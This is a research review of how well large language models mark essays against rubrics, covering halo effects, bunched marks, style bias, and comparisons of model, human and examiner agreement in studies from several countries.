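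### Halo effects

A marker who admires an essay's prose may also give it too much credit for reasoning. This is a halo effect, in which an overall impression or one strong quality affects the scores for other criteria. Psychologists have documented it in human ratings for over a century. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites this research as a reason to have the judge assess one criterion at a time instead of the whole rubric at once.

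In the revolt example, a halo would change the pattern of errors. If one good impression makes the judge overlook both faults together half the time, the essay with the gap scores either 1.00 or 0.80, with equal probability. The expected score is still 0.90, but the chance of a perfect mark rises from a quarter to a half. A halo can also lower the score if noticing the bad inference makes the judge stricter about the background and the sources.

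Halo is difficult to measure because good writers tend to be good at several things, so scores for different criteria should correlate to some extent. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, dealt with this by first estimating the score that each essay should get on each criterion, given its overall quality, the difficulty of the criterion and the severity of the judge. The halo measure uses only what is left over:

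$$H = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i<j} \text{corr}(e_i, e_j)$$

Here $e_i$ is the difference between the actual and the expected score on criterion *i*, on a standardised scale. Five criteria make ten pairs, and *H* is the average correlation across those pairs. If a judge's scores for grammar and argument tend to be too high on the same essays, *H* goes up.

Twelve LLM judges marked 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which has five criteria. Their halo averaged 0.264 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. Before collecting the data, Sunkavalli had registered a plan to compare this average with that of trained human markers on a set of American school essays. The human average was 0.148. The gap was slightly more than the 0.10 that the plan required, which suggested that models were more prone to halo than people.

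A follow-up check reversed this result. In the first comparison, the models had marked Portuguese essays while people marked English ones, using different criteria. Sunkavalli therefore had the models mark the same American essays as the human markers, using the same criteria.

| Essays | Model judges, median | Human marker 1 | Human marker 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
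| ASAP set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

On these essays, no model showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected of the two human markers. Sunkavalli treats the question as unresolved, partly because the check was added only after the first result was known.

A halo of 0.3 in one study and 0.2 in another doesn't show that the second judge is better at keeping criteria apart. Sunkavalli found halo values between 0.00 and 0.26 when analysing the human markers alone, but the same marks on the same essays gave values between 0.36 and 0.59 when the analysis included the models. The values changed because the expected scores depend on who else is in the analysis, and the leftovers change with them.

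Comparisons within one set-up are more informative. In another unplanned test, six of the cheaper judges marked 125 of the Brazilian essays again, with a separate request for each criterion. The median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and it fell for five of the six judges. This suggests that much of the halo comes from giving all the scores in one response. But the measure shows only that errors on different criteria go together, not whether polished prose raised the marks for argument or a good argument raised the marks for prose.

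### Verdicts that the criteria do not explain

Some judges also give a separate overall verdict after scoring the criteria. In principle, this could solve the problem with adding up scores, since the verdict could give more weight to a failed inference than to three extra topics. But the verdict may then not follow from the criteria at all.

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, measured how closely judges' verdicts followed their own scores. Four judges compared chatbot answers from Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions. They rated each pair of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. Feuer and colleagues fitted a regression to predict the verdict from the five scores:

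$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5}\beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $o_i$ is the overall verdict on pair *i*, $f_{ij}$ is the score on criterion *j*, and $\beta_j$ is the weight that the judge appears to give that criterion. The error term $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of the verdict that the scores don't explain. A second version let criteria interact, so style, for example, could count for more when an answer was correct. The table uses whichever version fitted better. Its last column shows how often the software failed to extract a score from the judge's response and recorded "no preference" instead.

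| Judge | Variation in verdicts left unexplained | Scores not extracted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% | 8.0% |
| QwQ-32B with reasoning | 51.9% | 0.6–2.7% |
| QwQ-32B without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% | 0.8–5.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B with reasoning | 70.8% | 7.9–40.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% | 13.5–21.3% |

The figures for DeepSeek-R1-32B are hard to interpret because so many of its scores were missing. GPT-4o-mini had almost no missing scores, but a quarter of the variation in its verdicts was unexplained. Some of that variation may be legitimate, because the instructions told the judges to decide how much each criterion mattered for each question. A judge that followed them could weight correctness heavily for a maths problem and style heavily for a poem. Those differences would appear as unexplained variation in a regression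 that uses one set of weights for all questions. All four judges are also old models by now.

A verdict that departs from the criteria can still be a good one. A historian who fails the essay with the gap despite its eight ticks would also look inconsistent in this analysis. But the criterion scores then no longer show the student why the essay got its mark.

Feuer and colleagues also found correlations above 0.93 between most of the criteria, and concluded that the judges hardly distinguished them. Unlike Sunkavalli's measure, these correlations don't control for overall quality. The benchmark compared models of very different strength, and a much stronger model may well be better on all five criteria, so a halo effect is only one possible explanation.

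The scores for individual criteria can also have little to do with the text. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) showed that a simple classifier could partly predict a judge's verdicts from the wording of the criteria, without seeing any answers. That could just mean that some criteria are easier to meet than others. In a more worrying experiment, they generated one answer designed to meet a medical criterion and another designed to violate it, and the judge's verdict changed as it should have in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. When they kept the answer and reversed the meaning of the criterion, the verdict changed only 16.8% of the time for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small and outdated model, and stronger judges would probably do much better. Some of the generated answers may also not have violated the criterion as intended.

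Current judges still have difficulty when a rubric doesn't specify how to weigh criteria that favor different essays. In the revolt example, the essay with the gap wins on three criteria, the sound essay wins on two, and they tie on five. Equal weights would determine the winner, but a rubric that only lists the criteria doesn't. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "silent value completion" for a judge's picking a winner in such a case without stating the trade-off it relied on.

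Pan and colleagues showed six open models only a list of which of two answers was better on each of five criteria, not the answers themselves. They told the models to name a winner only if one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and explicitly ruled out going by the majority of criteria. The models handled all the clear cases correctly, but on the 1,345 conflicts, where each answer was better on some criteria, they named a winner between 9% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. When the researchers swapped the order of the answers, a model picked the same answer both times in 577 cases, and it was always the one that won on more criteria. A judge that chose this way would prefer the essay with the gap to the sound one, because it wins on three of the five criteria.

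When the rule was explicit, letting models reason before answering almost eliminated the problem, and three models broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgements. But reasoning can't supply a trade-off that the rubric leaves out. When GPT-6.1 Sol judged short answers using a rubric that didn't specify a trade-off, it failed to state the one behind its decision in 29.8% of 400 conflicts. The tasks were simple ones, such as arithmetic and unit conversion, where the conflict was easy to see. If the same happens with a long essay, the student may have no way of knowing that breadth counted for more than the argument.

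## How closely do model marks on essays match expert marks?

Most researchers who have compared model judges with expert markers used essays from outside the humanities.

### Psychology essays at three universities

OPRAISE's *AI in University Assessment* (May 2026) gives one of the most detailed comparisons of model and expert marks. The project, led by the Cambridge psychologist Deborah Talmi, collected 761 essays by 125 psychology students, all of which staff had already marked for the students' degrees. According to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, the Cambridge essays all came from invigilated exams, the Manchester Metropolitan essays were all coursework, and Nottingham's were a mixture.

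GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked each essay out of 100. The table compares the human marks with an average of the three models' marks, weighted towards the more accurate models. UK universities sort marks into five bands: First (70 and above), upper second (60–69), lower second (50–59), Third (40–49) and Fail.

| University | Essays | Same band | Average difference in marks | QWK |
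|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

The last column is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). Like Cohen's kappa, it corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1, but it weights each disagreement by the square of its size:

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

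Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of essays that the human marked *i* and the model marked *j*, and $E_{ij}$ is the share that random pairing of the same marks would produce.

Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) published the full analysis in October as *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*. They measured accuracy only on the 608 essays not used to choose the prompts, and the figures hardly changed. Their data also show why band agreement is a poor measure. At Manchester Metropolitan, 36% of the essays had human marks in the 60s, so giving every essay 65 would have matched the human band slightly more often than the models did. At Cambridge, giving every essay 65 would have matched the band 53% of the time, compared with 63% for the models. But this method would have a QWK of 0 at both universities, and the models scored above 0, so they did detect some differences in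 quality.

The models' rankings of the essays correlated with the human rankings at 0.68 for Cambridge, 0.48 for Nottingham and 0.39 for Manchester Metropolitan. In earlier research on compulsory units in UK psychology degrees, correlations between two human markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93, so only the Manchester Metropolitan result falls below the human range.

The October analysis largely rules out the range of marks at each university as the cause of these differences, though the researchers suspected it in May. When Corsi and colleagues adjusted for the mix of grades, the 3.1-point difference in average error between Manchester Metropolitan and Cambridge shrank by only 0.4 points. The rest arose because the models were less accurate at Manchester Metropolitan on essays in the same band. For essays with human marks in the 60s, they were off by an average of 5.4 points there and 2.4 at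 Cambridge. The assignments, the students' writing or the human marking could be responsible, but the study can't separate them.

### The choice of prompt

The researchers chose each model's prompt by testing 27 versions on a fifth of the essays. The prompts varied in three ways:

- **Criteria:** no rubric, a summary of the grade boundaries, or the university's full rubric.
- **Expected marks:** no information, the usual distribution of grades, or that distribution plus a warning against bunching marks in the middle.
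- **Method:** mark directly, mark criterion by criterion, or choose a band before choosing a mark.

Each model did best with a different prompt, and none of those three prompts included the full rubric. Adding it made Gemini's marks less accurate by an average of 1.26 points and made almost no difference to the other two. The warning about bunching didn't make any model more accurate on average, and it lowered the marks from Claude and GPT, which were already too low.

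The prompt affected the size of the error much more for some models than for others. Gemini's typical error (root mean squared error) ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 points depending on the prompt, while GPT's ranged only from 8.8 to 9.5. The best prompt also differed between universities, but that difference may be due to chance, because the comparison used only 27 Cambridge essays.

### Middling marks

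All three models gave marks that bunched together around 61. As a result, they gave weak essays too much and strong essays too little.

| Human mark | Average error of the models' marks |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50–59 | +2.9 |
| 60–64 | −1.7 |
| 65–69 | −3.9 |
| 70 and above | −11.9 |

When human markers scored two essays 10 points apart, the models scored them only 2.5 to 3 points apart on average.

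Some of this would happen with any second marker. A mark of 75 may reflect a generous marker as well as a good essay, so an independent mark for the same essay will tend to be lower. Suppose two human markers have the same average and spread, and their marks have a correlation of 0.6. If the first marker puts an essay 12 points above average, the second will on average put it only about 7 points above. But this effect doesn't explain why the models' marks were also less spread out, with standard deviations between 46% and 83% of the human ones.

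Uncertainty may explain part of the narrower spread. Let *r* be the correlation between the model's marks and the human marks, $s_m$ and $s_h$ their standard deviations, and *d* the difference between their averages. Then

$$\text{mean squared error} = s_h^2 + s_m^2 + d^2 - 2r s_h s_m$$

$$\text{QWK} = \frac{2r s_h s_m}{s_h^2 + s_m^2 + d^2}$$

For a given correlation, the squared error is smallest when $s_m = r s_h$, so a marker who can't tell essays apart well will make smaller errors by staying near the middle. If the averages match, however, QWK is highest when the two spreads are equal. Even a model that ranked every essay perfectly would have a QWK of only 0.8 if its marks had half the human spread.

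Corsi and colleagues found this trade-off when they tried to correct Claude's marks. Adding 3.9 points to every mark reduced the average error from 7.39 to 6.71 points and raised QWK from 0.39 to 0.46. Also stretching the marks to match the human spread raised QWK to 0.49 but increased the average error to 7.58, because it exaggerated Claude's mistakes along with the real differences between essays. A university can therefore correct a model that is too harsh overall fairly easily, but it can't recover distinctions that the model never made.

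### Agreement between models

The models agreed with one another much better than with the human markers. Their intraclass correlation was 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement. Each model also gave nearly the same mark when it marked an essay again. This makes the marks reliable but not necessarily valid. The models agreed with one another most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they matched the human marks least well.

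Averaging the models helped little because they tended to make the same mistakes. If three markers each have a typical error of σ, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+2\rho}{3}}$$

Averaging the marks of three markers reduces the typical error by 42% if their errors are independent. Corsi and colleagues found correlations of 0.74 to 0.78 between the models' errors after controlling for the human mark. Averaging reduces the typical error by only 8% at a correlation of 0.76. The weighted average was not significantly better than the best single model at any of the three universities.

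Some of these shared errors may be the human marker's. If a tired marker gives a good essay 58 and all three models give it 65, the analysis counts this as three models making the same mistake. Each essay had only one official mark, so there was no second mark to check it against. To find out how often this happens, new experts could mark the essays on which the models agreed with each other but not with the official mark.

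Some older models were less consistent. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them on 67 Italian essays from a psychology course. Each model marked the essays three times, and its marks agreed only weakly across the three rounds. Agreement with the human marks was too low to be statistically significant.

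### Length, vocabulary and sentence complexity

The OPRAISE models gave higher marks to essays that were longer or had a wider vocabulary, more complex sentences or more linking words. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 such features. Twenty correlated reliably with the models' weighted average mark, but only five correlated reliably with the human marks.

The University of Cambridge announced the results under a headline about "style over substance", which overstates the evidence. Most of the links between style and marks were small. The strongest, for range of vocabulary, was small to medium and came mainly from Gemini and Claude. These are only correlations, and students who know more may write longer essays and use more specialised words.

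The comparison with human markers isn't entirely fair either, because averaging three models removes some of the random variation that remains in the human marks, which makes correlations easier to detect. The pattern also varied between universities. The models' marks correlated more strongly than the human marks with 29 of the 33 features at Manchester Metropolitan and 27 at Cambridge, but with only 14 at Nottingham.

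### Overall marks and single criteria

A model's overall mark can be close to a human's even when its marks for individual criteria are far off. Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), a team based mainly at Cardiff University, measured this on 50 first-year bioscience essays in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*. They had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant mark seven criteria, then combined the marks using the course's own weights. They tried four set-ups, which differed in whether the models marked many essays in one chat and whether they were given human marks and feedback.

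| Difference from the human marks | Overall mark | Single criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Average across essays, lowest and highest set-up | −3.6 to +7.3 | −8.0 to +16.1 |
| Individual essays | −24 to +21 | −37 to +40 |

The largest average difference was for content, where GPT-4o's marks were 16.1 points higher than the experts'. Differences on individual essays ranged most widely for organisation. The overall mark hides such errors when one criterion is marked too high and another too low. A student could therefore get roughly the right total but be misled about what to improve.

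The models also bunched their marks in the middle. On the researchers' estimated trend, an essay that a human marked at 50 would get about 66 from a model, and one marked at 80 would get about 67. The trend probably exaggerates the bunching, because the team deliberately picked essays with unusually high and low marks, and each essay had only one human marker, so some of those marks were probably extreme partly by chance.

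Showing the models human marks and feedback brought only modest, inconsistent improvements. Kay and colleagues suspect the rubric's wording was partly responsible, since models may not be able to distinguish an "excellent" essay from an "outstanding" one. That might also explain why full rubrics didn't help in the psychology study.

Other research has found better agreement on overall scores. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tested open models on nearly 40,000 essays by American school students and learners of English. The best model, Llama 3.1-70B, gave each American essay a single score from 1 to 6. With the full rubric, it reached a QWK of 0.60, and its scores averaged only 0.05 points below the human scores.

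It did worse on essays by English learners, where it scored six traits from 1 to 5. Even with the better of two prompts, its average QWK was 0.32. Its grammar scores were especially low, about a full point below the human ones, with a QWK of 0.20. Its scores for cohesion, the trait most closely related to how the whole essay fits together, were only 0.12 points below the human ones, with a QWK of 0.57. A short list of traits generally worked better than the full rubric for scoring traits separately, while the full rubric worked better for a single overall score.

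These results also suggest that models don't always overvalue length compared with human markers. On the American essays, length correlated at 0.71 with the human scores but only 0.47 with Llama's. On the essays with six traits, however, the model was more sensitive to length than people were (0.33 against 0.18).

In *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) found much weaker agreement on similar school essays. None of the six models they tested, including GPT-5 mini, had a QWK above 0.30 on two sets of American essays, although two human markers reached 0.72. The low QWKs were partly due to how the models used the scale. On one set, Llama 3's scores correlated at 0.57 with the human scores but had a QWK of only 0.30, so it ranked the essays better than its QWK suggests.

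Mathew and colleagues also found that models gave too much credit to short, underdeveloped essays and penalized small language errors in well-developed ones. Human markers may overlook a spelling mistake when the argument is good, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't test this explanation with their data.

### Estonian school-leaving essays

Estonia plans to move its school-leaving exams online, and researchers there tested whether models could help to mark them. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) used 1,545 essays from trial exams, each marked by two people. Five older models marked the essays on nine criteria in separate requests, for a total out of 27.

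The researchers then checked whether each model's total for an essay fell within the human range, which runs from the sum of the lower of the two human marks on each criterion to the sum of the higher ones. This is a generous test, since the range can be wider than the gap between the two markers' totals. Even so, the models' totals fell inside it for only 46 to 68% of year 9 essays and 36 to 55% of year 12 essays, depending on the model. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that the models were "always staying within the human score range".

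The year 12 exam expects longer reasoning and at least two sources. GPT-4.1 marked this exam much too high, with totals 4.7 points above the human average of 13.9. Stricter instructions reduced the gap only to 4.3 points.

Karjus and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 write 20 essays for a year 12 task and then mark them using the stricter instructions. It gave 19 essays the full 27 marks and the other 26. The same judge gave the students' essays an average of 18.2.

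No person marked the 20 essays, so these scores don't show that GPT-4.1 favours its own writing. The model had received the rubric's criteria as writing advice, so its essays may have met them better. In Park and Han's Korean study, human readers also gave model-written essays higher totals than students' essays. Human markers could separate the two explanations by marking the 20 essays mixed in with students' work, without knowing which were which.

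### Preferences between equally correct texts

An expert's mark usually reflects both correctness and less tangible qualities, such as originality. Ying, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, tried to isolate those other qualities with WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of AI-written texts in English and Chinese, including stories, poems, speeches and argumentative essays.

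An automatic filter first removed texts with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the task. Trained annotators then scored the remaining texts from 0 to 3, where 3 meant creative work of publishable quality. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the two texts weren't too different in length.

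Fourteen model judges chose the text that the annotators preferred in 53.9% of pairs on average, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement varied widely between models. Doubao 1.5 Pro agreed with the annotators on 68.7% of the English pairs, while OpenAI's o3 agreed on 48.1% of them and 42.0% of the Chinese ones. One specialised reward model reached 81.8% in English, but two similar models reached only 57% and 63%.

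These low figures don't necessarily mean that the judges were missing something obvious. Ying and colleagues didn't report how often a new human reader would agree with the annotators, so the highest achievable score is unknown. The preferred and rejected texts were also only loosely matched on length. Among the English texts, the preferred ones varied three times as much in length as the rejected ones.

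*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges on 526 texts from the same benchmark and found they did only slightly better. On average, they were right about 58% of the time, with or without a rubric. GPT-5.2 was right 53% of the time without a rubric and 57% with one. Without a rubric, its verdicts were also inconsistent on 46% of the pairs when the two texts swapped places.

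Rubrics helped much more when quality was easier to define. On Chinese research reports, a rubric raised the judges' average accuracy from 55% to 71%, but long reports could still mislead them. One user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation was uncertain. The report covered simulation software at length but had only a few sentences on the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

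### Evidence from the humanities

Creative writing is only a partial substitute for humanities essays, and only one of these comparisons used humanities essays marked by experts. In that study, *The Effect of Rubric Language on Essay Scoring Accuracy in LLMs* (Pol and Xie, 2025), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked only ten essays from AP US History, a university-level course for American school students.

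With the official rubric, the models gave exactly the same score as the experts about 74% of the time. Pol and Xie then reworded the rubric to sound more positive or more negative while trying to preserve its meaning. The positive version raised scores by 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 6, and the negative version lowered them by 1.2.

A teacher who phrases a rubric in terms of faults could therefore get noticeably lower marks without intending to. But ten essays are too few for a precise estimate. The researchers also relied on an automatic similarity measure to check that the meaning was the same, and it could miss a real change in the standard. The essays and their scores were public, so the models may have seen them during training, which would make the 74% too high.

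Historians have also written rubrics for assessing AI systems' own answers to history questions. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026) reports what its researchers believe is the first evaluation of this kind in the field of history. It doesn't test how well a model marks students' essays. None of the studies above includes university essays in philosophy or literature.

Most of the evidence on university humanities essays therefore has to come from other subjects. Psychology is a reasonable substitute in some respects, because its essays also require students to weigh evidence and make critical judgements. The tendency towards middling marks is the finding most likely to carry over, since it appeared in psychology, bioscience and school essays and in several families of models. The agreement figures are much less likely to carry over, because the same three models had a QWK of 0.61 at one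 university and 0.33 at another in the same subject. Neither figure is a good predictor of agreement in a philosophy department.

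## Are human readers less easily swayed?

Comparing a model's marks with experts' marks is a good test only if the experts mark well. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a research synthesis, notes that most studies use human ratings as the benchmark even though human markers disagree with one another. A stronger objection is that model judges copy human weaknesses. They learned from human writing and preferences, so if they overrate confident, polished prose, human markers may too.

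The experiments described so far had mixed results. Human readers penalized mismatched citations that models ignored, and some LLM judges preferred formatted answers far more strongly than people did. But labeling a comment as written by a person or an AI swayed people and not models.

### The Dr Fox lecture

The best-known evidence that people are easily swayed too is a 1973 experiment by Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly. They gave an actor a false biography, introduced him as Dr Fox and had him lecture on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige* (Armstrong, 1980) describes an hour of double talk, false logic and irrelevant jokes, followed by half an hour of discussion. The 55 people in the three audiences, who included psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers, found the lecture clear and stimulating. *Reevaluating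 ‘Dr. Fox Effect,’ Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson* (Kurtz, 2014) reports that nine said they had read Dr Fox's publications.

The experiment had no control group, so nobody knows how the same people would have rated a sensible lecture. Its yes-or-no questionnaire may also have encouraged them to agree. In *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (2014), Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad showed the original film to students to test several possible explanations for the favourable ratings. They dropped the flattering introduction, reversed the wording of the questions and warned students about the tendency to agree. They also showed the film to graduate students who had studied game theory. Every group still rated Dr Fox favourably.

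But Peer and Babad also asked the students whether they had learned anything, which the original 1973 study had not done. Almost all said no. They had enjoyed the lecture without being fooled about its value, although the question itself may have prompted some of them to think harder about the content.

People's reasons for paying attention also affect how easily style sways them. Ware and R. G. Williams later filmed lectures that varied separately in content and expressiveness. When students knew they would be rewarded for correct test answers, a more expressive delivery affected only their ratings of the lecturer's enthusiasm. Without the reward, it had a larger effect on all their ratings and affected their test scores more than the amount of content did. The effect on ratings may therefore partly reflect better teaching, not just charm.

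Armstrong tested a similar effect in writing, which is closer to essay marking. He rewrote the conclusions of four management papers to be easier to read, and made harder versions of two. 32 management academics, most of whom had refereed journal articles, rated the competence of the research from 1 to 7. The easy versions averaged about 3.3 and the originals about 4.1. The two harder versions scored slightly below their originals, so difficulty didn't always help. Armstrong made the easy versions partly by cutting adverbs and adjectives, and some of those words may have been useful qualifications. Still, the result suggests that experts can take plain prose as a sign of weak research.

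### Confident wording and factual errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether confident wording hides mistakes from human readers. They had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound cautious or assertive, or to use simple or complex language. Crowd workers marked which kinds of error each answer contained. The researchers then checked a subset of the answers themselves. The table excludes answers in which the model refused.

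| Instruction to the model | Factual errors reported by crowd workers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% of answers | 20.3% of answers |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

In ordinary answers, the crowd workers reported about a fifth as many errors as the researchers found, and in assertive answers less than a tenth as many. Complex language made little difference to how many errors the workers reported. The researchers checked only about 300 answers across the five conditions, so their percentages are imprecise, but they found no sign that assertive answers were more accurate.

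Crowd workers also struggled to judge one quality at a time. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included some answers to the wrong question. The workers rightly marked these as irrelevant but, in what looks like a halo effect, they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, even though neither fault depends on the question.

The results support the objection that human preferences are a flawed standard. They are weaker evidence about expert markers, because the crowd workers earned only £0.60 for checking each pair of answers, and looking up every fact would have taken a long time. Hosking and colleagues suggest that using trained annotators, or several annotators per answer, would reduce the problem.

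The evidence that models acquire this preference from people is weak. One of the models, Llama 2 13B, was trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, and its answers sounded more assertive than those of other models with similar quality ratings. But the models also differed in other ways, and a model that writes assertively doesn't necessarily reward assertiveness as a judge.

### Arguments that change people's minds

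*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, August 2026) compares how people and models respond to the same arguments. It uses 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post an opinion and publicly acknowledge any reply that changes their mind. In each pair, one reply had changed the poster's mind and the other had not. Eight models read every reply separately, played the part of the poster and decided whether it had changed "their" view.

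The models agreed with the posters barely more than expected by chance, with Cohen's kappa between 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.178 for GPT-5.5. The researchers used regressions to find which features of the replies were associated with persuasion. In the table, a figure above 1 means replies with more of the feature were more likely to persuade, and a figure below 1 means they were less likely.

| Feature of the reply | People (odds ratio) | Models (odds ratio) |
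|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links to outside sources | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Bullet points or numbered lists | 1.06 (borderline) | 1.05 |
| Vocabulary different from the post's | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Definitive words such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| "We" and "our" | 1.03 (not significant) | 0.90 |

Length and links were the two strongest cues for both people and models, as the objection predicts. But definitive language was associated with success only among people, so people seem more easily swayed in this respect. Models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post, whereas people favoured replies that brought in something new. If the same tendency affected essay marking, a model might undervalue an original argument, but the study didn't test essays. These findings are also correlations, and longer replies may have succeeded because they contained better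 arguments.

The low kappas don't show that the models judged the arguments badly. A bad argument can change someone's mind, and each label records one person's reaction, when the models knew almost nothing about that person. Chen and colleagues didn't measure how well another person would have predicted those reactions.

The models' answers also depended heavily on the role they played. When playing the poster, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted 84% of the successful replies and 75% of the unsuccessful ones. When playing an outside observer predicting the poster's reaction, it accepted 24% and 17%. It accepted far fewer replies as an observer, but was no better at telling the two kinds apart.

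### How far do expert markers agree?

Professional examiners have more training than crowd workers, and exam boards in England check their consistency. Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics* (2016) describes how senior examiners agree on a "definitive" mark for some answers, which then appear unannounced among the answers that other examiners are marking. These answers typically make up about 5% of an examiner's work.

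Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, used such data to estimate how often students receive the "definitive" grade, the one that the senior examiners' marks would have given them. Its *Marking consistency metrics an update* gives probabilities ranging from 0.96 for a mathematics qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. Errors of more than one grade are much rarer. According to the education magazine Tes, the probability of receiving a grade within one grade of the definitive one was above 0.95 for every qualification Ofqual examined.

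Markers disagree even on short answers. Ofqual's slides for a *Summer Series Symposium* cover 39,091 marks for six-mark geography questions. The difference between marks was zero in 49.5% of cases and at most one mark in 87%.

Agreement between human markers on whole essays is often described as substantial. Mathew and colleagues report a QWK of 0.72 between two markers of American school essays, and *ICLE++* (2026), a collection of marked essays by learners of English, reports 0.755 for overall quality. Fox, Samra and Jung (2026) found lower agreement in English in *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*. Two examiners independently marked 32,534 answers from mock papers for GCSEs, the exams that students in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about 16. Their QWK was 0.84 in maths, 0.69 in science and 0.65 in English.

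GPT-5.5, the best model for English, agreed with each of the two examiners more closely than they agreed with each other. Its average QWK with them was 0.75, which was higher than the QWK between the examiners (95% confidence interval for the difference: 0.04 to 0.14). The English results cover only 899 answers to eight questions, at least one of which asked for creative writing. The researchers also work for Medly AI, whose mock exams they used.

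### Why a model can agree with examiners more than they agree with each other

Disagreement between markers limits how well a judge can appear to perform, but that limit is higher than the markers' agreement with each other. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, treats each mark as a true score plus a random error. The true score is the average mark the essay would get from the whole population of markers. Marks from two markers both contain errors, so they agree less with each other than with a model that always gives the true score.

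Let $\rho_1$ be the share of the variation in one examiner's marks that comes from true scores, and $\rho_2$ the same share for the average of two examiners. If all the marks have the same average and spread, the earlier ceiling on correlations also applies roughly to QWK, so a marker with no error would reach about $\sqrt{\rho_2}$ with the two-examiner average. A third examiner, who makes errors like the first two, would reach about $\sqrt{\rho_1\rho_2}$. With $\rho_1$ at 0.65, as in GCSE English, $\rho_2$ is about 0.79 and the formulas give these values:

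| Who marks the essays | QWK with one examiner | QWK with the average of two |
|---|---|---|
| Another examiner | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| A marker with no error | 0.81 | 0.89 |

GPT-5.5's 0.75 is between the two values in the first column. The model could therefore exceed the examiners' agreement simply by marking less erratically than they do. Uto found the same pattern in simulations, where a perfect predictor of the true scores reached a QWK of 0.890 with the average of two simulated markers, while the markers had a QWK of 0.683 with each other.

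"True score" is a misleading name because it means the average opinion of examiners. If every examiner adds two marks for elegant prose, those two marks are part of the true score, and a model that copies the preference will look more accurate than one that ignores it. High agreement between models and people therefore doesn't rule out that they share the same weaknesses.

### Disagreement that is not error

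These formulas also treat all disagreement as random error, which *ICLE++* gives reasons to doubt. Some of its annotators' disagreements came from using half points, and they settled these with a rounding rule. Others were about whether an essay had to address every part of the question, which a clearer rubric could settle. But annotators also disagreed about the coherence of ideas, which *ICLE++* describes as often subjective and possibly dependent on the annotator's background. They tended to agree more about organisation and linking words.

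Two historians can also legitimately disagree about whether an unstated premise is acceptable. Ofqual acknowledges that some answers may have more than one legitimate mark and that its measure doesn't account for this. Counting every legitimate mark as correct would raise its probabilities somewhat.

Researchers could partly separate the two kinds of disagreement by having people mark the same essays again some months later. If each marker's two sets of marks correlated at 0.85, but marks from different people correlated at only 0.65, about 15% of the variation would be random error and another 20% would be stable differences between markers. Those differences could still include biases, such as one marker's dislike of long sentences, so researchers would need to examine the reasons for them.

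### Shared errors and individual ones

Defenders of human marking can accept that markers are biased but argue that their biases vary. Several people usually mark a student's essays during a degree, and one who likes ornate prose may be followed by one who dislikes it. If a university used one model for all its marking, the same bias would affect thousands of essays.

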